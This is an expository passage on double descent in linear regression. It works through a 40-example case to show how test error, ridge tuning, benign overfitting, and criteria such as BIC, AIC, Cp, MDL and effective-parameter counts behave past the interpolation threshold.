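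The infinite errors are averages over training sets, and any one training set gives a finite error. At d = n, only one direction is perpendicular to all the inputs but one, and the remaining input's component in that direction is sometimes almost zero. Fitting that example's noise then requires enormous coefficients.

Gaussian features simplify the analysis, but Hastie and colleagues obtained the same limits, as n and d grow in proportion, for other independent features with bounded moments. They also obtained them for features computed by a layer of random neurons with a suitable nonlinear response.

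### An example with 40 training examples

Belkin, Hsu and Xu plotted the curve for n = 40, noise variance 0.04 and 100 features whose squared coefficients fall off as 1/j². The calculation is easier with infinitely many features. Suppose feature j has squared coefficient 6/(π²j²), so that the squares add up to 1, and the features are added strongest first. The first 15 features carry 0.961 of the signal, so T is 0.039 + 0.04 = 0.079. The multiplier is 1 + 15/24 = 1.625, and the expected test error is 0.079 × 1.625 ≈ 0.13.

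| Features d | T | Multiplier of T | Missed signal S(1 − n/d) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.040 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.150 | 1.15 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 0.079 | 1.63 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.060 | 4.33 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 38 | 0.056 | 39.00 | 0 | 2.18 |
| 42 | 0.054 | 41.00 | 0.05 | 2.27 |
| 55 | 0.051 | 3.86 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 1.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.043 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

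Test error has its first minimum at 13 features, where it is also about 0.13. It peaks at 40 features, falls to a second minimum of about 0.47 near 55, and then rises towards 1.04, the error of always predicting zero. The second descent is real, but a modeller who believed the textbook U-shaped curve and stopped at 13 or 15 features would have had a much lower test error than one who went past the peak.

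Whether the largest model is the best depends on the order in which the features are added. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also considered adding their 100 features in random order, so that each new one brings 1% of the signal on average. Below the threshold, no model then has a lower test error than the 1.04 from predicting zero. Beyond the threshold, test error falls all the way to d = 100, where it is 0.67. The model with all 100 features has the same error in any order, but if the strong features come first, the best smaller model has an error of about 0.12.

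At d = 55 and d = 100, the training error is zero whichever feature order the modeller used. BIC, or any similar score computed only from training error, d and n, must therefore rank these two sizes the same way for both orders. But the smaller model predicts better when the strong features come first, and the larger one predicts better when the order is random.

The formula also gives a peak in expected test error as the number of examples, n, grows. With 55 features, raising n from 40 to 53 raises the error from 0.47 to about 2.8. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) also calculated a double descent in sample size for a nonlinear model, in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*. Their model is a two-layer network that squares its hidden units' inputs and learns from noisy labels.

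### Small singular values, variance and norm

Each singular value of X measures how much the training inputs vary along one of a set of perpendicular directions in the space of coefficients. Least squares divides the part of y that belongs to each direction by that direction's singular value s. If s is 0.1, one unit of noise in that part of y becomes an error of 10 in the coefficients. The total contribution of noise is T times the sum of 1/s² over the nonzero singular values, so a single value near zero can ruin the fit.

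For Gaussian features, the smallest nonzero singular value is roughly the gap between √d and √n. With n = 40, that is about 2.5 at d = 15, close to zero at d = 40 and about 7.8 at d = 200. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) bases its explanation on this U-shape. As the number of features grows, the smallest positive eigenvalue of their covariance matrix falls and then rises, while the test error rises and then falls.

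Having as many parameters as examples is therefore not the real cause of the peak. Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition*, give the discrete Fourier transform as a counterexample, which engineers routinely use on noisy signals. It fits n wave coefficients to n equally spaced measurements, so d equals n. But the columns of its matrix are perpendicular and equally long, so all the singular values are the same and the noise is not amplified.

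Below the threshold, bias and variance behave as the textbooks describe. Beyond it, the squared bias S(1 − n/d) grows with d because n examples determine a smaller share of the d coefficients, while the variance Tn/(d − n − 1) shrinks. Hastie and colleagues attribute the second descent to this fall in variance, and the table supports them. Between d = 42 and d = 55, the squared bias (missed signal) rises by 0.22, but the variance (amplified noise) falls by about 2.0. After d = 55, little variance remains, and the squared bias rises faster than the variance falls.

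Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, in the 2018 paper that named double descent, instead emphasized the shrinking norm of the fitted coefficients. The same derivation gives the expected squared norm beyond the threshold,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\beta\|^2 = S\,\frac{n}{d} + T\,\frac{n}{d-n-1}.$$

In the example, the norm of the fitted coefficients is 3.11 at d = 42, 0.86 at d = 55 and 0.21 at d = 200. The sum of squares of the true coefficients is 1. Up to about d = 55, the norm falls because the fit contains less amplified noise, and predictions improve. From there to d = 200, the norm falls by three quarters because the fit loses signal, and predictions get worse. A small norm is therefore a useful sign of good predictions only if the true function also has a small norm in the available features.

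### Tuning the ridge penalty

The other possible cause of the peak is the lack of regularization. Ridge regression replaces the factor 1/s with s/(s² + λ), which changes almost only the directions with small singular values, the ones that cause the peak. With λ = 2, a unit of noise produces a coefficient error of 0.05 instead of 10 when the singular value is 0.1. When the singular value is 6, the error only falls from 0.167 to 0.158.

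If we knew S and T, the best ridge penalty for independent features would be λ = dT/S, which is about 2.2 in the example at d = 40. With that penalty, Hastie and colleagues' large-sample formula gives a test error of about 0.26 at d = 40, where the minimum-norm solution has infinite expected error. At 15, 55 and 200 features, tuned ridge has test errors of about 0.12, 0.41 and 0.85.

The peak therefore disappears, and so does the second descent, leaving a single U-shaped curve with its minimum near 14 features. In this example, the second descent was only a recovery from a rise in error that a suitable penalty prevents. Someone who tuned λ at every size would have seen no reason to doubt the classical curve.

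In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result for a different way of enlarging the model. Their inputs have many independent Gaussian coordinates, and a model of size d is fitted to d random combinations of them. With the best λ at each size, a larger model is never worse on average, whatever the noise level, the sample size or the true coefficients. The theorem does not cover the example above, where the strong features come first. At d = 200 the first feature carries 61% of the signal, but ridge regression penalizes its coefficient at the same rate as the other 199. A penalty that grew with j, like the one Wilson put on the high-degree terms of a polynomial, would suit this example better.

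Hastie and colleagues also studied an intermediate case, in which the omitted share of the signal falls smoothly as (1 + d/n)⁻². The error of tuned ridge was lowest near d = n, where the minimum-norm solution has its highest error. They also showed that a modeller can get these benefits without knowing S and T, because leave-one-out cross-validation finds a penalty that is as good in large samples. This method predicts each training example from a fit to all the others and picks the λ with the smallest error.

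The evidence beyond linear regression on Gaussian inputs is experimental. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues trained random-feature classifiers on 500 clothing images, and tuning the penalty removed the peak in test error that otherwise appeared as they added features. For five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, test error with tuned weight decay was "largely monotonic" in width, but no single strength of weight decay was best at every width.

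Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved that, for independent Gaussian features, an extra training example never increases the average error of tuned ridge regression. They also constructed an exception with two features, one common and noiseless, the other rare and very noisy. Going from one example to two raises the lowest error that tuning can achieve from below 8.157 to above 8.179. The increase is tiny, but it shows that tuning one penalty cannot guarantee that adding examples will reduce error for every kind of data.

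### When the larger model wins

Hastie and colleagues showed that if every feature in the model is equally informative and nothing is left out, the minimum-norm solution never has its lowest error beyond the threshold. The lowest error can lie beyond the threshold if the first n features leave out much of the signal. Suppose the share left out is (1 + d/n)⁻ᵃ and the total signal exceeds the noise variance. Hastie and colleagues proved that the lowest error then lies beyond the threshold whenever a is at most 1 plus the ratio of noise to signal. With a = 1, half of the signal is still missing at d = n. In the example with 40 training examples, only 1.5% is missing at d = n, so there is little to gain by adding more features.

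Noise, by contrast, favours smaller models. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) studies models that add waves in random order to fit randomly chosen, noisy measurements of a signal. Without noise, the best model uses every wave. Once the noise has as much energy as the signal, no model does better than predicting zero.

In both of these settings the features are uncorrelated, which is unusual in practice. Hastie and colleagues therefore considered features that are all noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities, on which the outcome depends. An example is a thousand survey questions that reflect twenty underlying attitudes. Each new question adds its own error but also carries information about the attitudes, and with enough questions the errors average out. In this setting, test error falls steadily beyond the threshold and is lowest in the limit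 of infinitely many features. The best ridge penalty for very large models is zero, even when the outcomes are noisy, because the measurement errors in the features already act as a penalty. They add roughly the same amount to every diagonal entry of XXᵀ, just as λ does.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out in general when a minimum-norm fit to noisy data predicts almost as well as the best linear rule. They call this benign overfitting. The answer depends on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the features' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions. (These are unrelated to the ridge penalty λ.) Two effective ranks summarize the eigenvalues after the first k:

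$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both equal m. If a few of them dominate, both are much smaller. Let k* be the first k at which r_k is at least bn, where b is a fixed constant. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, noise raises the test error by

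$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The k* strong directions add a term k*/n to the error, which corresponds to the roughly d/n that d ordinary parameters add in the exact formula when d is well below n. The remaining directions absorb the noise and add a term n/R, which corresponds to the formula's n/(d − n − 1) for large d. For the fit to be benign, k*/n and n/R must both be small, and so must r₀/n, which controls how much of the signal the fit loses.

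Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0005. Then r₀ is 60, so r₀/n is 0.06. For any b up to 100, k* is 10, and the two noise ratios are 0.01 each. The fit passes through every noisy outcome, mostly by using the weak directions. Values along these directions differ almost completely from one example to the next, so they have little effect on predictions for new inputs. The weak directions act on the 10 strong ones like a ridge penalty of about 50, their total variance. BIC adds 6.9 for each weak direction.

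Independent features of equal variance can't satisfy all the conditions. Both effective ranks then equal d, so adding features to make n/R₀ small also makes r₀/n large, and the fit loses the signal, as in the last rows of the table. Benign overfitting requires a few directions that matter for prediction and very many more that don't.

It is less clear how common such data are. For a fixed covariance with infinitely many directions, Bartlett and colleagues found the conditions very restrictive. If the eigenvalues fall off like k⁻ᵃ times a power of log k, overfitting is benign only when a = 1 and the logarithm makes their sum finite. Data with a large but finite number of dimensions meet the conditions much more easily. For example, adding a small amount of independent noise to every feature is enough if the number of features grows faster than n and the noise is neither too large in total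 nor exponentially small. The choice of norm also matters. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, benign overfitting can depend heavily on whether the features are Gaussian.

### Generalized aliasing and multiple descent

Transtrum and colleagues think bias and variance are the wrong way to divide up the error, because neither has a predictable shape. Their alternative is named after aliasing, the effect in signal processing where high frequencies show up as false low ones because a sound was sampled too rarely. Similarly, whatever a regression leaves out, including noise, distorts the coefficients of the features it includes.

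They divide the error into three parts. Model insufficiency is the signal that the model leaves out, and adding features can only shrink it. Data insufficiency is the part of the included signal that the examples do not determine, and adding features can only increase it. Generalized aliasing is the distortion, and it accounts for every peak. The exact formula splits in the same way, into T, S(1 − n/d) and the remaining multiple of T. For independent features this is mostly a relabelling, since the aliasing term is what others call variance. Its advantage is that one can use the inputs alone to study how strongly a design amplifies distortion, before collecting any outcomes.

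The main theorem describes how adding a column to the matrix X can change its smallest nonzero singular value. If the new column is linearly independent of the existing ones, that value cannot rise. If it is a linear combination of them, the value cannot fall. Normally the first n columns are independent and every later one is a combination of those, so there is one peak, at d = n. But if dependent and independent columns alternate, the amplification can rise and fall repeatedly. Transtrum and colleagues use this to explain a model of the energy of metal alloys, whose test error has several peaks below the threshold and nothing special at the threshold itself. The theorem gives an upper limit on the distortion, so it shows where peaks can occur but not how high they will be.

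Test error can also have more than one peak when the features have very different variances. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues simulated 30 features, 15 with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1, and made the outcome depend almost entirely on one of the low-variance features. As the number of examples grew, test error peaked near 15 and again at 30. With about 15 examples, the data only just determine the coefficients of the high-variance features, and the signal from the low-variance features acts as noise. Ridge regression with a tuned penalty removed both peaks.

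Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, tested the causes of a peak on real data. They reconstructed maps of sea surface temperature from up to 200 sensors, using 100 patterns learned from a random 80% of the weekly maps, and tried all 16 combinations of four design choices. A peak required both something outside the model, either measurement noise or the omitted patterns, and an arrangement of sensors that amplified it. The peak usually came near 100 sensors, but sometimes came with fewer when the sensors were placed randomly. Regularization suppressed it in every case. The two factors correspond to T and its multiplier in the exact formula, which gives no peak when T = 0.

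### Curves without a second descent

Some regressions have no second descent because they have no region beyond the threshold. Principal-component regression, for example, replaces the original features with the directions in which the training inputs vary most, and the modeller chooses how many directions to use. Because n examples vary in at most n directions, there are at most n to choose from. Using them all fits the training data exactly and gives the minimum-norm solution on the original features, however many of those there are, so the curve of test error against the number of directions ends at the threshold.

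The second descent is less clear-cut for polynomials. In the exact formula, it comes from features that keep the same typical size, so each new one makes the training inputs easier to tell apart. But for points strictly between −1 and 1, high raw powers of x are almost zero, and the entries of XXᵀ approach fixed values of 1/(1 − x_i x_k) as the degree grows. The smallest singular value then levels off, at a very small value if the points are close together, and so does the amplified noise. Rescaling the powers changes which exact fit has the smallest norm, and therefore how far the error falls. This is why scaling mattered so much for the degree-1,000 polynomial in the blog version of "Deep Double Descent".

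## BIC, AIC and MDL applied unchanged past the interpolation threshold

In the regression with 40 training examples, BIC with a known noise variance follows a single U-shaped curve, then rises in a straight line. If the variance has to be estimated, BIC instead falls to minus infinity at the interpolation threshold, where test error is highest.

### BIC in the regression with 40 examples

The noise variance σ² is 0.04, and the features enter strongest first. Write RSS for the sum of squared training errors. With σ² known, and without a constant that is the same for every model,

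$$\mathrm{BIC} = \frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{0.04} + d\log 40,$$

where log 40 is 3.69. RSS differs between training sets, so the values below use its expected value. The total noise variance, including the omitted features, is again T, as in the test-error formula of Belkin and colleagues. Each fitted coefficient removes one of the n dimensions in which the residuals can vary, so the expected RSS is (n − d)T up to d = n and zero from there on.

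Usually σ² is unknown. Sardy, van Cutsem and van de Geer (2026), in *The Pivotal Information Criterion*, write out both versions of BIC for linear regression. In the second, the maximum-likelihood estimate RSS/n takes the place of σ², and (after multiplying by n) the criterion becomes

$$\mathrm{BIC} = n\log\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n} + d\log n.$$

| Features d | Expected RSS | BIC, variance known | BIC, variance estimated | Test error |
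|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.26 | 150 | −63 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2.94 | 110 | −68 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 1.98 | 105 | −65 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 126 | −57 | 0.26 |
| 38 | 0.11 | 143 | −95 | 2.18 |
| 40 | 0 | 148 | −∞ | ∞ |
| 55 | 0 | 203 | −∞ | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0 | 738 | −∞ | 0.85 |

With the variance known, BIC is lowest at 15 features, where test error is within 1% of its minimum, which occurs at 13. BIC therefore works very well for choosing a model here, but it tracks test error poorly. BIC rises by only 5 between 38 and 40 features and then by 3.69 for each further feature, with no peak and no second descent.

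With the variance estimated, BIC has a local minimum at 10 features and rises until 27. Then it turns down. From 35 features on it is below the local minimum, so a modeller who searched every size up to 39 would choose 39, one of the sizes with infinite expected test error. (The table puts the expected RSS inside the logarithm. Averaging the logarithm itself would lower the value by about 1 at 10 features and by about 51 at 39, which makes the plunge steeper.)

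The reason is clear if we divide this BIC by n and take the exponential, which gives (RSS/n) × n^(d/n). The second factor is the penalty, and it equals n, here 40, at d = n. Multiplying by at most 40 cannot offset an RSS that goes to zero. From d = n upward, the criterion is minus infinity for every model, so it no longer ranks them.

One common remedy is to estimate σ² once, from the residuals of the largest candidate model, but this doesn't work if that model fits the data exactly, because its residuals are all zero. Sardy and colleagues note that σ² is difficult to estimate whenever features outnumber examples, and that the classical proof that BIC finds the true model assumes the number of candidate features stays fixed as n grows. Baraud, Giraud and Huet (2009), in *Gaussian model selection with an unknown variance*, obtained guarantees for finite samples, but their analysis of the classical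 criteria assumes that no candidate has more than n/2 parameters. When the features are in a fixed order, their explicit condition for FPE, a close relative of AIC, allows at most 15 parameters when n is 40.

The BIC curve can also be misleading when the variance is known. With Belkin and colleagues' 100 features in random order, BIC is 742 at 10 features, 296 at 30 and 148 at 40, then rises, so its minimum is at the interpolation threshold. Just below the threshold, the omitted features still contribute a variance of about 0.6, which makes the total noise 16 times the value in the formula. Each extra coefficient fits some of that noise and lowers RSS/0.04 by about 16, while the penalty rises by only 3.69. The version with estimated variance does better with few features because RSS/n includes the omitted signal. It has a local minimum at zero features, which is the right choice below the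 threshold, but it still falls to minus infinity at 40.

The strongest-first example also favors BIC because the second descent doesn't bring test error below that of the best smaller model. Chen and colleagues computed the classical criteria for a random-feature model with 200 training examples, where the second descent did. Test error peaked at d = 200 and then fell below its value for every smaller model, but the classical BIC still selected a model of moderate size.

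### Directions without curvature

BIC's derivation assumes that the log-likelihood curves more sharply in every direction as examples accumulate, and so replaces the log-determinant of the curvature matrix with d log n. In linear regression the curvature matrix is XᵀX/σ². With n examples it has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, so when d exceeds n the likelihood is flat in at least d − n directions.

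With a single training example whose two features both equal 1, XᵀX is a 2-by-2 matrix of ones, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which one coefficient rises as the other falls. The determinant is zero, so the Laplace approximation gives infinite evidence if the prior is also flat. BIC stays finite only because its formula drops the determinant.

With a Gaussian prior, the Laplace approximation is exact in linear regression for any d, because the likelihood times the prior has a Gaussian shape. The error therefore comes entirely from the next step, replacing the log-determinant with d log n. Christensen (2024), in *Double Descent*, explains that the distribution of the outcomes depends only on the part of the coefficient vector that lies in the space spanned by the training inputs. Given that part, the posterior distribution of the rest is the same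 as the prior. Using d log n, however, assumes that the data have narrowed the plausible range by a factor of about √n in every direction. At d = 200, the data contain no information about 160 directions, which account for 590 of BIC's penalty of 738, whereas an exact average over the prior adds no penalty for them.

In a neural network, a Gaussian is also the wrong shape for the posterior. Hodgkinson and colleagues describe the parameter values that fit the data exactly in an overparameterized model as a surface, which is generally curved. In linear regression the surface is flat, so adding a Gaussian prior can make the posterior Gaussian. When the surface is curved, a single Gaussian around one of its points misses most of it.

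BIC's other term, the maximized likelihood, also stops being informative, because every exact fit has zero residuals and therefore the same likelihood, whatever d is. BIC's rise between 55 and 200 features, 145 × 3.69 = 535, could be calculated before collecting any data. BIC also can't distinguish a good exact fit from a bad one with the same number of features. In this example, adding a vector of length 10 in a random flat direction to the minimum-norm solution raises the expected test error by 100 but leaves the training error and BIC unchanged.

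### MDL's codes beyond the threshold

The two-part code fails for a similar reason, and it fails by MDL's own standard because a shorter code exists. The sender rounds each parameter to a grid, and the best grid spacing is 1/√(nI), where I is the curvature per example. As I goes to zero, the spacing grows without limit, so the shortest code uses no digits for a flat direction. A sender with 200 features could set 160 coefficients to zero, fit the 40 outcomes exactly with the others, and transmit only those. A code that uses half of log n for each of the 200 coefficients is longer than it needs to be, and the rising line beyond the threshold reflects that extra length.

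Normalized maximum likelihood doesn't count parameters, but its normalizer, the integral of the maximized likelihood over all possible outcome vectors, must be finite. In linear regression with known variance, a rotation splits the n outcomes into d coordinates that the model can match exactly and n − d that it cannot match at all. The maximized likelihood is constant in the matched coordinates and a bell curve in the unmatched ones, so its integral is infinite for any d ≥ 1 if the coefficients may take any value.

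Below the threshold there is a workable remedy. If one restricts each matched coordinate to an interval of length L, the log of the normalizer becomes

$$d\,\log\frac{L}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}.$$

If the typical size of the fitted values stays fixed, the matched coordinates grow like √n, so L must too, which gives the familiar (d/2) log n. At d = n no unmatched coordinates are left, and the complexity reaches n log(L/√(2πσ²)), where it stays for every larger model. Dwivedi and colleagues call such a measure trivial because it depends only on the volume of the allowed region, not on the inputs or d. The resulting code assigns the same code length to every dataset in the region, so it doesn't compress any of them.

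Truncated NML thus gives a curve that is flat beyond the threshold. This avoids BIC's penalty, which keeps growing with model size even when the models fit equally well, but it gives no reason to expect a peak or a second descent. MDL needs a different code for these models that does not assign the same length to every exact fit.

Small models can also have infinite complexity. *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* examines this in the Poisson and geometric distributions, which have one parameter each. One of the four remedies it discusses is to ignore the divergent term, which gives BIC. Because the two models have the same number of parameters, BIC picks the one with the higher maximized likelihood, which favours the more flexible Poisson model.

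### Error at the training inputs and at new ones

AIC has a further problem, which has nothing to do with flat directions. In regression with known variance, multiplying AIC by σ²/n gives Mallows' Cp, a criterion from 1973:

$$C_p = \frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2 d}{n}.$$

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, distinguish two kinds of prediction error that users of Cp often treat as one. Fixed-X error is the average error on new outcomes at the training inputs, and Cp is an unbiased estimate of it. This error would matter to an agronomist who repeats an experiment next year with the same fertilizer doses on similar plots. Random-X error is the error at newly drawn inputs, and double descent curves plot this error. When the training inputs are random but reappear at prediction time, Rosset and Tibshirani use the term Same-X error, which is Fixed-X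 error averaged over the training inputs.

The next table gives both errors for the example, with all features held fixed in the second column, including those outside the model.

| Features d | Error at training inputs | Expected Cp | Error at new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.26 |
| 38 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 2.18 |
| 55 | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.47 |
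| 200 | 0.080 | 0.400 | 0.85 |

Up to the threshold, Cp exactly matches the error it is meant to estimate. But that error barely changes between 24 and 38 features, while the error at new inputs grows thirteenfold. AIC selects 24 features, which gives a test error about a third above the minimum. BIC comes closer to the minimum, although it is not designed to minimize prediction error.

The small singular values that cause the peak explain the difference. Along a direction with singular value 0.1, one unit of noise becomes a coefficient error of 10. Predictions at the training inputs multiply that error by 0.1, so the noise adds one unit to their total squared error, the same as in any other direction. A new input varies along that direction with variance 1, so the coefficient error adds 100 to its squared error on average.

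Rosset and Tibshirani calculated how much variance the move to new inputs adds. For least squares with Gaussian inputs and d below n − 1 it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}\cdot\frac{d+1}{n-d-1}.$$

In the example this is 0.001 at 5 features, 0.01 at 15 and 1.48 at 38. When d is much smaller than n the two kinds of error nearly coincide, which is why AIC's users could ignore the distinction for so long. The omitted features add some bias as well, and Rosset and Tibshirani proved that for least squares neither addition is ever negative. (Under heavy ridge regularization the extra variance can be negative, and the error at new inputs can then be the smaller of the two.)

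Correcting Cp for the extra variance, and estimating σ² by RSS/(n − d), leads to

$$\frac{(n-1)\,\mathrm{RSS}}{(n-d)(n-d-1)},$$

which Rosset and Tibshirani identify as the Sp criterion that Tukey proposed in 1967. Substituting the expected RSS, (n − d)T, gives T(n − 1)/(n − d − 1), which is precisely the exact test error below the threshold. A criterion that uses nothing but RSS, n and d therefore predicts the peak in this example, on average, and it is older than either BIC or MDL. The estimate is noisy, since near the threshold RSS rests on very few dimensions. Even at d = n/2, having to estimate σ² raises its variance roughly sixteenfold. Sp also stops at the threshold. The formula is 0/0 at d = n and zero for every larger model.

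Beyond the threshold, the error at the training inputs cannot change, because every exact fit predicts the training outcome y_i at the input x_i, whatever its size and however the modeller chose it. A fresh outcome at x_i differs from y_i by two independent noise terms, so the expected squared error is 2σ², or 0.08 in the example, with σ² from the noise in the new outcome and σ² from the fit's own error. Cp still rises, to 0.40 at 200 features, because its correction 2σ²d/n is valid only up to d = n. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, point out that when the excess error of a sequence of exact fits goes to zero at new inputs as n grows, their excess error at the training inputs remains σ².

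Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, concludes that the error at the training inputs cannot descend a second time. She simulates a linear regression with 100 training examples in which only the first 50 features matter. As she adds features, the error at new inputs shows double descent, whereas the error at the training inputs follows a U-shaped curve and is constant from d = 100 features on. She gives this as one reason why statisticians did not report double descent earlier, since many of their intuitions come from problems with fixed inputs. She argues that the bias-variance trade-off and double descent do not strictly contradict each other, because they concern different errors.

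The bias-variance equation holds for error at both training inputs and new inputs, but the claim that bias falls as a model becomes more flexible depends on fixed inputs. Curth shows this with a nearest-neighbour rule, which has no overparameterized regime. The rule predicts the average outcome of the k closest training examples. At a training input, k = 1 has no bias because the closest example is the input itself. At a new input, the closest example may be some distance away, and averaging several neighbours on different sides can reduce the bias. With 100 examples, five features and no noise, intermediate values of k predicted best at new inputs.

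Curth's explanation accounts for only part of the history. Tukey's criterion and Breiman and Freedman's 1983 work both dealt with random inputs, and their formulas include the peak. The formulas stop at d = n because ordinary least squares has no unique solution beyond it. The distinction between fixed and random inputs still matters in practice because, as Curth notes, training inputs can recur when data are recorded coarsely, such as when a continuous measurement is reduced to two categories. Fitting such data exactly harms predictions, and a larger model cannot undo that harm.

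The distinction between training inputs and new inputs accounts for the behavior of AIC and Cp, but not that of BIC or MDL. A code predicts each outcome in turn, usually at an input that has not occurred before, so its length does not measure error at the training inputs. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) defends BIC by saying that it is meant to estimate the marginal likelihood, not predictive accuracy. But with more parameters than examples, BIC does not estimate the marginal likelihood accurately either.

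## Counting effective parameters instead of parameters

BIC's penalty keeps growing with d even when extra parameters no longer make the fitted model more flexible. One fix is to keep the idea that test error is U-shaped in complexity, but measure complexity by something other than d. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the double descent curves for trees, boosting and linear regression come from plotting test error against the wrong quantity. They find that the curves become U-shaped when test error is plotted against a suitable count of effective parameters.

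### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth and colleagues reran three experiments from the 2018 paper that named double descent, mainly on 10,000 MNIST digits. The original random forest experiment increased model size by adding leaves to a single tree up to the threshold, and by adding trees after it. Curth and colleagues varied tree size and the number of trees separately. Test error fell as a fixed number of trees grew larger, and then either rose or levelled off. Adding trees of a fixed size lowered the error and never raised it. The double descent curve appeared only when they joined the two curves, and its peak was at the join. Switching earlier from larger trees to more trees moved the peak, and switching early enough removed it.

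Gradient boosting gave the same result. This method adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. The original experiment added ten-leaf trees until the training error was about zero, and from then on averaged several such predictors.

It is harder to separate different ways of adding parameters in linear regression, because adding a feature seems to be the only one. Curth and colleagues use the fact that, beyond the interpolation threshold, the minimum-norm solution is the same as principal-component regression on all n principal directions. That method finds the directions from the inputs alone, then fits one coefficient for each. Each new feature therefore adds a fitted coefficient until d = n. After that, the number of coefficients stays at n, and new features only change the directions.

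Test error also followed ordinary curves when Curth and colleagues varied these two quantities separately. It was U-shaped in the number of directions used, and with that number fixed, it fell as excess features improved the directions. When they alternated between the two quantities, they produced curves with several peaks, some beyond d = n. They also produced a second descent in models that never fit their training data exactly.

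The argument is convincing for trees and boosting, because the experimenters switched from one kind of model to another. It is weaker for regression, because minimum-norm least squares is the same rule on both sides of the threshold, and a modeller who only adds features will reach the peak without switching anything. The split into two quantities also does not explain why the error is so high when all n directions are in use. Explaining that still requires small singular values, which Curth and colleagues found that excess features increase.

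### Weights on the training labels

Finding the hidden axes separately for every method would be laborious, so Curth and colleagues turn to a general count. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes,

$$\hat f(x_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_0)\,y_i.$$

If the weights do not depend on the outcomes, and each outcome has noise variance σ², the prediction has variance σ²‖s(x₀)‖², where ‖s(x₀)‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For ordinary least squares with d below n, adding up ‖s(x_i)‖² over the training inputs gives exactly d. Statisticians have therefore long used this total as an effective number of parameters for other methods. Curth and colleagues extend it to any set of m inputs:

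$$p = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|s(x_j)\|^2.$$

A nearest-neighbour rule that averages the outcomes of the 5 closest of 100 training points gives each of those outcomes a weight of 0.2. The squared weights add up to 0.2, and multiplying by the 100 training points gives an effective parameter count, p, of 20. Averaging over 20 neighbours would lower p to 5.

It matters a great deal which inputs one uses. At a training input, an exact least-squares fit puts a weight of 1 on that example's own outcome and 0 on all the others, so p equals n for every such fit. At new inputs, exact fits can differ widely. In all three experiments, p at new inputs rose up to the point where the method of adding parameters changed and fell after it. (For trees the weights depend on the training outcomes, so p is no longer an exact measure of variance.)

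### Effective parameters in the regression with 40 examples

For independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the average of p at new inputs has a simple formula. The average sum of squared weights is the factor by which noise enters the test error, so

$$
p=\begin{cases}
\dfrac{nd}{n-d-1} & \text{if } d\le n-2,\\[3mm]
\dfrac{n^2}{d-n-1} & \text{if } d\ge n+2.
\end{cases}
$$

With the features added strongest first, the example gives these values:

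| Features d | p at training inputs | p at new inputs | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 15 | 25 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 30 | 133 | 0.26 |
| 38 | 38 | 1,520 | 2.18 |
| 42 | 40 | 1,600 | 2.27 |
| 55 | 40 | 114 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 40 | 10 | 0.85 |

A count of 1,520 from 38 features means that the weights are large and of both signs, and that the variance of a prediction is p/n = 38 times the noise variance.

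Below the threshold, the expected test error is T(1 + p/n), where T is the total noise variance. Tukey's Sp criterion estimates this quantity, so a classical formula already used this count implicitly. Beyond the threshold, the test error is T(1 + p/n) plus the missed signal S(1 − n/d), which p does not measure.

Plotting test error against p therefore gives two separate U-shaped curves, neither of which has a second descent. For models with fewer than 40 features, the error starts at 1.04 at p = 0, falls to its minimum of 0.13 at p = 20 (13 features), and then rises steeply. For models with more than 40 features, p decreases as features are added. Their error falls from 2.27 at p = 1,600 to about 0.47 near p = 114, then rises towards 1.04 as p goes to zero.

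The two curves do not coincide, however, so the same value of p can correspond to very different errors. With 16 features, p is 28 and the test error is 0.13. With 100 features, p is 27 and the test error is 0.67, of which 0.60 is missed signal. If Belkin and colleagues' 100 features enter in random order, the ranking reverses, because the model with 16 features then has an expected error of 1.49 while the model with all 100 still has 0.67. The order does not change p, which depends only on the inputs.

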